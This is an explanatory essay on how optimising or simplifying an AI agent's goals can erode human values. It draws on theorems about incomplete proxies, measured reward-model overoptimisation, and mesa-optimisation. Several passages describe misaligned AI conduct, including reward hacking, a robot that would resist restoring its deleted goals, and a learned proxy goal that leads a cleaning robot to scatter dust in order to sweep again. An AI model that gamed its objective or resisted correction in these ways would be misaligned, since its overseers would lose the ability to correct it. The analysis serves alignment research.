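They gave the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement.

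Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16, and that no amount can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through a state with 5 units of everything and a utility of 20, the best possible. Someone who stopped watching at that point would conclude that the proxy worked well. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

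The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

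The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low. Suppose that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Then for any u, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold B. If the omitted attribute's minimum value is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

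The proof starts with the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, some state in it scores highest on the proxy. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute further, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every state in the set, so its utility must be below u. The robot will end up in a state that scores at least as high on the proxy, so that state's utility will also be below u.

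Roughly, compactness requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described when this is likely by defining the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is how much utility the human gains from putting one more unit of resources into it. The compactness condition holds if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, each attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit, and sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Most goods plausibly behave this way, since the thousandth hour of advertising revenue matters less than the first. The converse of the theorem also holds. If the compactness condition fails, there is some proxy that the robot can optimise completely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

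The requirement about the minimum is the more doubtful one for human values. If the worst that can happen to an omitted good is that it disappears, the damage depends on how bad its absence is. The theorem also gives no timescale for the decline, and it assumes the robot never stops.

### Four goods and a budget of 100

The loss from omitting a good depends heavily on whether other goods can make up for it. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources among four goods, x₁ to x₄, and true value is the sum of their square roots. It does best by giving each good 25 units, for a value of 4 × √25 = 20. If its goal omits one good, it gives the other three 33.3 units each, and true value is 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3. Omitting a quarter of the goal reduces true value by only 13 per cent, because having more of the other goods makes up for most of the loss.

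Suppose instead that true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. The best division is the same and gives a value of 12.9. But the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so the agent lowers true value further each time it takes more from the omitted good.

| Units left for the omitted good | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a sum of logarithms |
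|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 17.3 | No lower limit |

The logarithm of a good's amount has no minimum, so the right-hand column satisfies the theorem. The square root has a minimum of zero, which isn't low enough to bring total value below 17.3.

Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts, so the right-hand column represents the same preferences as a product when outcomes are certain. The two differ when there is risk. A product of amounts can't fall below zero, so an agent can lose at most the value it had. With logarithms, L has no limit, so no finite saving would justify even a tiny chance of losing the good completely.

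Extra resources don't always make up for a dropped good. Suppose an agent with the three-good goal raises the budget from 100 to 1,000. If true value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of each good, it rises to 54.8, compared with the original 20, and people might reasonably accept the loss of the missing good. If true value is the product of the amounts, it is zero at either budget.

Human values probably include both goods that have substitutes and goods that don't. Someone who can no longer go to the opera can go to concerts instead, but no number of concerts would make up for having nobody to hear them. Yudkowsky's three examples all seem to have no substitute, so they are good evidence that some parts of human values are fragile, but they provide little evidence of how common those parts are.

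### Changing the goal before it does damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for ways to make an incomplete goal safe. One is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. The human then gives the robot a proxy that scores the included attributes as U would if the omitted ones stayed at their starting values, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the human omitted those attributes because there were too many to list, so the robot would have to avoid changing attributes that nobody has named.

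The human could also intervene at regular intervals, either to give the robot a new proxy or to switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its goal. The only safe course would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed an efficient robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use elsewhere. With such a robot, if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, any gain in the proxy also raises true utility within some region around the present state. The human has to change the proxy before the robot leaves that region, so the robot must not prevent the change or alter the world faster than the human can react.

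Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if U has diminishing returns and the constraint gets no looser as the amounts grow. At each step, the human gives the robot a goal with two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose the four goods in the square-root example start at 64, 16, 16 and 4 units, for a value of 18. The robot first balances the largest against the smallest, at 34 units each, which raises the value to 19.7. Next it balances one of the 34s against one of the 16s, and then it balances the remaining pair. After these three steps, every good has 25 units and the value is 20, although the robot's goal covered only two of the four goods at a time.

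So a very simple goal can work very well as long as somebody who holds the full goal keeps replacing it. This supports using approximations, and it means the danger comes from losing the full standard rather than from using a simple one. But the remedies require either a robot that can protect things it doesn't value or a human who can tell which attributes have become scarce, and both are hard to supply in practice.

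### What experiments have measured

Nobody can test what happens to human values when an AI pursues an incomplete goal to its limit, but researchers have used reward models to measure a milder version of the problem in language models. A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a developer who optimises a language model heavily for the reward it gives may get answers that score well but aren't good.

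Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could check the true score as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used K, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d = √K, the gain in gold score fitted these curves:

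Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α measures how quickly the true score rises at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 1. For best of n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain has fallen back to zero, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

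Larger language models gained less from the process, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models. Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that model but did not measurably change the gold score.

Training methods that use no separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a model's answers with human ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve in K. Smaller models, and those with less room to move away from the original, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training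 didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recent work asks how much better a proxy gets with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit in a simplified model. If a developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows a divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

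Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the data don't contain enough information to guide it. Aouad and colleagues recommended letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

Tests of the prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain achieved rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this relationship explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. The plain logarithm fit almost as well in several tests, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy data. Either way, returns diminish very quickly. If gains were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600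 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40 per cent, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

These results confirm that pushing harder on an imperfect goal eventually stops helping and can do harm, but they are weaker evidence about how bad the harm can get. In the theoretical model, an answer has average quality if the data contain no information about it, so a developer with bad guidance only misses out on the improvement it hoped for. In the experiments, every candidate answer came from the original model, so the worst outcome was an answer the model might have given anyway. The proxies were also inaccurate throughout, whereas a goal with a deleted part is exact except that it omits that part entirely.

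*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points to distinguish disappointing results from disastrous ones. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far lower than baseline value. People have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves, for example by draining marshes and stocking libraries, and an agent that rearranges it for unrelated purposes will undo much of that work. None of the language models in the experiments came close to catastrophe by this standard.

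*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes provably ends in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Simple or random behaviour is safe under these conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping at the peak does in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. That would make fragility a general problem for capable agents, although it still depends on the agent pursuing a single objective that nobody revises.

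### Grace's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether values are as fragile as Yudkowsky's examples suggest. In those examples, someone writes down a list of values and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. Grace pointed out that people have mostly given up describing things to computers in this way. Someone who tried to define a human face might forget the nostrils, but a system that has learned from many photographs produces faces that have them. She expected a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to make small errors rather than leave out whole categories. She also thought that a hundred people working for a hundred years might write a list that came quite close to describing human values.

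Grace also thought the argument relied on an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Some companies, political movements and individuals already have goals that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure restrain most of them. Grace didn't find this entirely reassuring, but she thought the question was how large the different effects are, and nobody had measured them.

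One reply challenged Grace's argument with her own example of image generators, which produce ordinary faces because they imitate the photographs they learned from. Searching instead for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like usually produces something that looks nothing like a face. An AI that tries to create as much of something as it can is doing that kind of search. Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses image generators this way, and that developers could similarly avoid building AI that pushes a learned value to its extreme. The evidence on reward models supports both sides, since modest optimisation improved the answers but further optimisation made them worse.

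Others replied that an AI may understand human values without pursuing them. When Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's proposal, there was reason to worry that an AI couldn't learn what people value. Progress in machine learning has since greatly reduced that worry, but it doesn't ensure that a system's goals will match the values it has learned about.

For goal simplification, the most important part of Grace's objection is the difference between getting a value slightly wrong and leaving it out. Suppose the true value of the four goods is the product of their amounts, and an agent divides the 100 units among them in proportion to the weights it gives them. If it gives two goods weights of 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1, it loses only 1 per cent of the best possible value. If it gives one good a tenth of its proper weight, that good gets 3.2 units and the others get 32.3 each, and the agent still achieves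 28 per cent of the best possible value. If it gives one good a weight of zero, that good gets no units and the total value is zero.

An agent that deletes part of its goal sets that part's weight to exactly zero. Grace thought this error was unrepresentative of systems that learn their values, so even if she is right about learning, her argument gives little reason to think deletion is safe. It does suggest that an agent short of memory should store every part of its goal roughly before it deletes any part.

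### How much a few principles recover

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) tests how well a short, rough description of preferences works. The method starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair someone preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as a preference for the more concise answer. The method then groups similar principles, checks how often each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps a handful of the best. Finally, a model that sees only these principles tries to reproduce the choices.

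When a model was given a few principles and asked to choose between pairs of answers, it matched well over half of the choices in a public set of human judgements, but far from all of them. Guessing would match half, so a list of principles that matched 70 per cent would be only two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Some of the gap reflects disagreement among people, who often judge the same pair differently, rather than a loss of values. Some of the agreement also comes from what the model already knew, since adding the principles made little difference on the original judgements. Their effect was much clearer when Findeis and colleagues reversed the judgements, so that the model had to favour the answers people had rejected.

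A short list of values can capture the main tendencies in how people choose between ordinary answers. But we can learn almost nothing from an average over ordinary choices about the parts of human values whose loss would matter most. People comparing two answers about holiday plans hardly ever have to choose between a world with conscious beings and one without them, so a list could match every recorded choice and still omit consciousness.

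### Who counts the loss

An agent that already holds human values has strong protection against losing them through its own choices. It judges L by its full utility function, so it counts the value of boredom or consciousness before deleting either. The more fragile its values are, the larger L is, and the more reason it has to keep them all and look for savings elsewhere.

Training, compression and competition can also simplify an agent's goals, and none of them involves this calculation unless somebody adds it. Suppose the agent with four goods could gain one unit of resources by dropping the fourth good from its goal. If value is a sum of square roots, the agent would get 20 by keeping the full goal and 17.4 by simplifying it, so it would refuse. Now suppose a process keeps whichever version of the agent scores best on the other three goods. The original agent scores 15 on those goods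 and the simplified one scores 17.4, so the process would keep the simplified agent and register a 16 per cent improvement. Nothing in the process or the simplified goal would then favour restoring the fourth good.

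## How small simplifications add up

An agent that judges a deletion by its full goal is well protected against a bad one, but this protection weakens with each deletion. After the first, the agent has only the shortened goal by which to judge the next, so it no longer counts the missing parts as losses. A long series of deletions can therefore look harmless at every step and still remove most of the original goal.

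Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses an imaginary Gandhi to describe the problem. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts a million for a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Perhaps he would be willing to take five such pills and no more. But he would decide about the sixth with only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and might then be just as comfortable with 90 per cent.

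### The ratchet in numbers

The same can happen to an agent that trims its goal clause by clause. In this invented example, the chess robot divides a budget of 100 units between chess and the spectators' safety. If it spends x on chess and y on safety, it values the result at

√x + w√y

The weight of safety in the robot's goal, w, starts at 1 and comes equally from ten clauses. Each clause the robot deletes lowers w by 0.1 and frees memory that improves its chess by 0.06. With its full goal, the robot spends 50 units of money on safety and 50 on chess, and gets a value of 14.14. As w falls, it moves money from safety to chess.

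| Clauses left | Loss the robot sees at this step | Sum of the losses it has seen | Loss by the original goal | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.026 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.26 | 2.38 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.36 | 4.14 | 0.60 |

Every deletion passes the test because the robot never sees a loss larger than 0.05. By the end, it has saved 0.60 and lost 4.14, nearly 30 per cent of the original value. According to the goal it started with, it should have deleted only one clause.

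The gap arises because a small move away from the best division of the budget causes very little loss, while a move twice as large causes about four times as much. The robot measures each move from its latest position, so it adds up ten small losses. Judged by the original goal, the loss is the larger one for the whole distance.

The ratchet occurs only when parts of the goal affect the same decisions. If the old checkers variant and the preference for wooden boards never compete for anything, deleting one doesn't change what the other is worth. A series of deletions that are each worthwhile by the reduced goal is then also worthwhile by the original one.

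Parts of a goal that affect the same decisions can also seem to have no effect when the agent examines them one at a time. Alexander imagined a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest belong to 51 religions of 1 per cent each. If a believer accepts bans on three of the other religions, the atheists will outnumber the remaining believers 49 to 48. Fifty-one small clauses of a goal might outweigh one large clause in the same way. The agent could delete any one of the small clauses without changing its decision, but deleting any three would change it.

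An agent with perfect foresight would not drift into all ten deletions by accident. The realistic agent in the theorem on self-modification predicts what its successor will do, so it would consider the combined effect of all ten deletions before making the first, and refuse it. But it would then miss the gain of 0.04 that the first deletion offers on its own. To get that gain, it has to commit to stopping after the first deletion.

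### Agents that choose almost perfectly

The robot in the example looks only one deletion ahead. Tětek and colleagues asked what can happen to an agent that considers its whole future and chooses almost perfectly. They used Everitt and colleagues' model, in which an agent chooses its next policy at each step. The agent can change itself in any way, and nobody corrects it. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99.

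They called the agent an ε-optimizer if its expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. They then measured its loss at a later step t as the gap between what it could still achieve from that point and what it will achieve, without discounting back to the start. The expected loss is at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent's possible loss starts at 0.01, a ten-thousandth of the maximum value of 100. It grows to 1 after about 460 steps and to the full 100 after about 920.

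Discounting causes this growth. Measured from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ. The agent may lose up to ε by that measure, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). Tětek and colleagues gave an example that comes close to the bound, in which each policy is replaced by a new one. With the numbers above, the agent acts perfectly for 917 steps and then takes a worthless action forever, which counts as a loss of only 0.01 from the first step. With heavier discounting, the failure can come sooner. If γ is 0.9, the agent can lose everything after about 67 steps. By the same reasoning, an agent with a fixed lifespan and no discounting could never expect to lose more than ε from any later point.

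Discounting also makes the condition for deleting part of a goal easier to meet, because it shrinks L. At γ = 0.99, a clause that will matter only after step 917 is worth at most 0.01 today, even if everything depends on it by then. The robot could delete it for a trivial saving and be right by its own discounted standard. Tětek and colleagues accepted that this is no problem for someone who really cares less about the distant future. But if a designer added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the robot would be discarding values that the designer never meant to discount.

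A perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong utility function does much better. If the function is never off by more than ε in any situation, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. In the worst case, the agent rates two actions at 0.99 when one is worth 1 and the other 0.98, and always takes the worse one. The error does not grow, because the agent never changes itself in a way that looks worse by its own function. This guarantee is useful when someone has rounded off a goal, but much less useful when they have deleted part of it. If a robot's goal lacks the clause about spectators' lives, its utility function is off by far more than 0.01 when the hall is on fire.

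A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most 0.01, the bound on its loss is 99.5 out of 100 from the start. In a world described by Tětek and colleagues, where one bad observation ends all further utility, such an agent can lose about two-thirds of the total.

The bound on ε-optimizers is a worst-case result. Many policies lie within ε of the best, and the theorem gives no probability that an agent will choose a disastrous one. The theorem also assumes an agent that can rewrite itself completely at every step, while real systems may be able to change only a little at a time. The example does not require self-modification, since a fixed policy with access to a clock could also act perfectly for 917 steps and then fail. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves seems to depend on requiring those agents to stay within ε of the best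 in every situation, not just at the start.

### Many values as cases of one

An agent with plenty of memory may still simplify its goals by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) described a process in which an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. He compared this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists have to balance simplicity against fit with the data, and Ngo thought that an agent simplifying its values balances simplicity against "conservatism", by which he meant preserving its existing values and goals.

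Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides others. In milder cases, someone combines several worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist, or a child's desire to win games grows into a desire for large achievements. People do this far more with morality than with other preferences such as taste in food, for which hardly anyone feels a need for a unified theory.

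Ngo applied the idea to AI systems that begin with a mixture of values. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to want whatever people would have wanted under ideal conditions. He said all this is speculative, and he expected early human-level systems to be more conservative than people because the systems have more room for complicated values.

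In Ngo's account, simpler goals do not necessarily reduce the computation an agent needs. Utilitarians can save computation by following simple rules, as in Hare's scheme, while someone with many separate principles may take longer to decide because the principles conflict or don't clearly apply. Ngo's example is religious scholars who endlessly debate what each rule requires in modern life. But an agent with a very simple value may need more complicated strategies to pursue it, so the agent as a whole might not become any simpler.

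Ngo suggested that if an agent merges all but one of its values, the remaining one will look disproportionately complex, and the agent may discard it. For example, if ten values take up 100 bits each and nine of them merge into one that also takes up 100 bits, the tenth goes from a tenth of the description to half of it. But deleting it still saves only 100 bits, so an agent that cares about simplicity only because memory is scarce has no more reason to delete it than before. There is extra pressure to delete the value only if the agent wants simple values for their own sake, or if something outside the agent favours them.

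### Moral insight or loss

Ngo gave the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake. After some reflection she becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means to good results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. By her earlier values she has become a liar, though she may believe that she now understands why honesty mattered.

One reader of Ngo's post asked why any agent would replace its final goals with a simpler one. If an agent values three things for their own sake and a fourth neatly generates all three, the reader argued, it still values the three and would at most use the fourth as a working approximation. The reader thought that people actually replace their values because they forget which ones were final.

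Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to serve as a standard. An agent may have no procedure for choosing between two conflicting moral rules, or may not even know what counts as lying. A broader value can settle such cases, but it changes the rules it replaces. Another participant doubted that an agent needs a broader value, since it could add an exception wherever two rules clash. Chess experts seem to learn this way, by steadily refining their rules and adding exceptions. But someone else pointed out that chess players also have a simple final goal, winning, and can check every rule and exception against it. It is unclear whether human values have a comparable goal.

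Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about how far a theory should simplify ordinary moral thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that philosophy should both systematize and correct it. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, answered that a theory's fit with the facts matters more than its simplicity, and he warned against "a hastily reached simplicity". By facts he meant the considered convictions of thoughtful people. He thought people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties because each one counts for or against an action but can give way to a weightier one.

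Ross's main target was the view that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James, so the view requires breaking the promise. Ross thought nearly everyone would disagree, and that it would take a much larger difference to justify breaking it. His opponents replied that broken promises damage trust, and that this harm outweighs the extra unit. If so, the simpler goal of producing the most good leads to the ordinary choice in ordinary cases, which makes any loss from simplifying hard to notice. The two views lead to different choices when nobody would ever find out about the broken promise.

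Ross, in effect, accepted simplifications that lost nothing. He first listed seven types of duty and then, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, reduced them to five by treating justice and self-improvement as ways of producing good. He was also willing to reject a conviction if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. But he refused to assume in advance that a reduction must exist. He found that the reason for keeping a promise couldn't be reduced to the reason for repairing a wrong, so he kept both.

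Critics complained that Ross's theory was too unsystematic. H. W. B. Joseph objected that people's obligations are not an unrelated heap, and John Rawls called such a view "half a conception" because it provides no rule for weighing one principle against another. Ross had a good reply to any opponent who recognizes more than one kind of good, which was that they also have to rely on judgement when choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure. This reply doesn't work against an opponent who values only pleasure, but that opponent's theory leaves out more than Ross's does.

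*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the pluralists with an argument from biology. It traces values to mechanisms that evolved at different times, operate at different levels and respond to different contexts, and concludes that no single utility function could replace them. This history makes a short formula unlikely, but it doesn't rule out every formula, since a long enough function could take the context into account. It also doesn't settle what an agent should do when two of the mechanisms conflict.

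Much of the dispute depends on what the original values are for. Sidgwick and Ross both treated moral convictions as evidence about what is right. On that view, a simpler theory can be an improvement because some of the convictions may be mistaken. But if a final goal is only a description of what an agent wants, there is no further truth for a simpler goal to capture, and an agent that adopts one has changed what it pursues. Reflection can still fill gaps in a vague goal without overriding anything the agent clearly valued.

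An agent can trust simple theories and still keep its complicated original values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor. The first says that a simpler theory is more reasonable to believe, other things being equal, while the second recommends simplicity only as a method. The second version justifies using simpler values only as a working approximation. To justify replacing its old values, an agent needs the stronger claim about belief, and it has to apply that claim to values.

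### When the picture of the world changes

Some agents have to restate their goals even if they don't want simpler ones. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. If an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might want to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

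De Blanc's solution was to translate each state s of the new model into a probability distribution φ over the states r of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

To find φ, he also looked for a translation in the other direction. He then chose the pair of translations that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions about what follows an action and what the agent will observe.

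One test of the method used an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five cells. A computer search from random starting points found several possible translations. The best of ten runs gave the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

Goals about the middle of the corridor are distorted more. According to the same translation, the central cell of the five-cell corridor is about equally likely to be either of the two inner cells of the old four-cell one. An agent that valued only the second cell from the left would therefore also give the central cell a utility of about 0.5. If it translated this goal back into the four-cell model, the second cell would have a utility of 0.85 and the third 0.14. After five such round trips, the figures would be 0.57 and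 0.40. The agent would then care a good deal about a cell it once valued at nothing, although it never decided to change its goal.

These errors build up only if the agent translates its latest version of the goal each time its model changes. If it translates the original goal instead, the error comes from only one translation. But it must then store the old model along with the goal, because the goal's terms have no meaning without it. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it takes too much computation for large models, so an advanced agent would need a better one. He also considered and rejected goals defined only by what the agent observes. These survive any change of model, but designers want changes in the world, and an agent may be able to manipulate its own observations.

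### Keeping the original in charge

An agent can keep small deletions from adding up by judging each one by its original goal and counting everything it has deleted so far. The robot with ten safety clauses would then delete one and stop. Storing the original text takes little memory, as shown earlier for archives, but making the robot obey it is harder, because a robot with five clauses left would judge restoring the other five by its current goal. By that goal, it would lose 0.57, plus 0.30 in chess. By the original goal, restoring them would bring 0.73 in better decisions, which outweighs the 0.30 lost in chess. The robot has the usual reason to protect its current, reduced goal from change.

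The commitment therefore has to come before the first simplification. Alexander suggested that Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Setting a clear limit in advance works better than deciding again before each pill, because Gandhi, once weakened by the pills, would want to set a new limit at 90 per cent. The friend is the stronger safeguard, since the pills don't affect him. For an AI system, people with the power to restore its goals could serve as the same kind of safeguard. Tětek and colleagues left such people out of their model, and presented their results as a reason for more research on keeping systems open to correction.

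Making a simplification reversible helps only if the original goal returns by default. The robot could suspend a clause for a year, with a timer that restores it unless the robot, judging by its full original goal, approves another year. If the robot had to choose to restore the clause, it would judge that choice by its reduced goal and probably leave the clause suspended. Even an automatic return can't undo what happened in the meantime, such as injuries in a hall that the robot chose while its safety clauses were suspended.

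Requiring the saving to exceed the estimated loss by a wide margin protects against errors in the estimate, which don't cancel out over many deletions. For example, an agent might consider deleting 1,000 clauses that would each save 1 unit and lose 1.5, with its estimates of the loss equally likely to be half or double the true value. If it deletes every clause whose estimated loss is less than the saving, it deletes the 500 or so whose loss it estimates at 0.75, saving about 500 units and losing about 750. If it required the saving to be at least twice the estimated loss, it would delete none of them. To choose a wide enough margin, the agent has to know how wrong its estimates can be, but Tětek and colleagues noted that its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

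Requiring a margin at each step doesn't stop the ratchet either if the steps are small enough. If the robot requires each deletion to save twice what it loses, it stops after deleting three of its ten safety clauses. But if it splits the ten clauses into a hundred pieces, each deletion saves a tenth as much, while the loss it sees at each step falls to about a hundredth. It could then require a saving ten times the loss and still delete all hundred pieces. To prevent this, it has to apply the margin to the total loss since the original goal.

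## Pressure towards simple goals from training, compression and competition

An agent can refuse to delete part of its goal if it judges the deletion by the original goal, but this doesn't protect the goal when something outside the agent simplifies it. Training changes a model's weights until it scores well, developers shrink the finished model to save memory, and rival systems compete for customers and resources.

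### Three meanings of "simple"

Arguments that such processes favour simple goals often conflate three properties. A goal can be short to describe, take little computation to evaluate, or be easy to achieve, and it may have one of these properties without the others. "Beat the world chess champion" is short, and the chess robot can tell whether it has succeeded by reading the result, but it may never succeed. "Do what people would want after a year's thought" is just as short, but the robot would need an enormous simulation to evaluate it. "Keep the museum's 10,000 chess pieces on the shelves listed in its catalogue" takes a whole catalogue to describe, but the robot can check any shelf quickly and can usually achieve the goal by leaving the pieces alone.

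A shortage of memory therefore puts pressure on the museum goal, and a shortage of computing time puts pressure on the goal about what people would want. Competition puts the most pressure on goals that use resources an agent could otherwise use to gain an advantage over rivals.

### Why training may favour short goals

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered trained models that themselves search for actions that serve a goal. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer and distinguished its own goal from the objective its developers use in training. If the model does as well as possible by its own goal, training chooses the weights θ* as follows:

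θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The developers' objective scores only the model's behaviour. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is to press buttons will behave identically in training and get the same score, so something other than the score has to determine which goal the model acquires.

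Hubinger and colleagues thought simplicity would be one such influence, because almost every training method has some bias towards simple solutions. Developers may add a penalty that keeps weights small, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without this penalty. A model of limited size also has to store everything it learns in the same weights, which favors compact solutions.

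This bias may help explain why a model would have a goal at all. Suppose a developer trains a model on a single maze whose solution has 10,000 turns. A list of the turns takes up about two kilobytes, while a program that can search any maze might fit in a few hundred bytes. A training process that favours short descriptions could therefore produce the search program, even though the model only sees one maze. A penalty on computing time favours the list instead, because following it is faster than searching.

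Varied tasks also favour search. In a toy model from the same paper, an environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power, meaning that it can halve the set of possible policies P times. It spends f(x) of them on building a model that can do x bits of optimization for itself, and divides the rest among the situations. The best x maximizes

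(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) is x² and P is 10,000, the best x is 5 for ten situations and 50 for a hundred. As the environment becomes more varied, preparing the model for each situation becomes less worthwhile than giving it a goal and letting it search.

Which goal it gets may again depend on the goal's length. Many proxy goals, which agree with the intended goal in familiar situations, will score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues expected that several of them would usually be simpler than the intended goal, if only because there are so many. A cleaning robot might come to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It would clean well in training but later, given the chance, would scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

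### Why it may also favour fast goals

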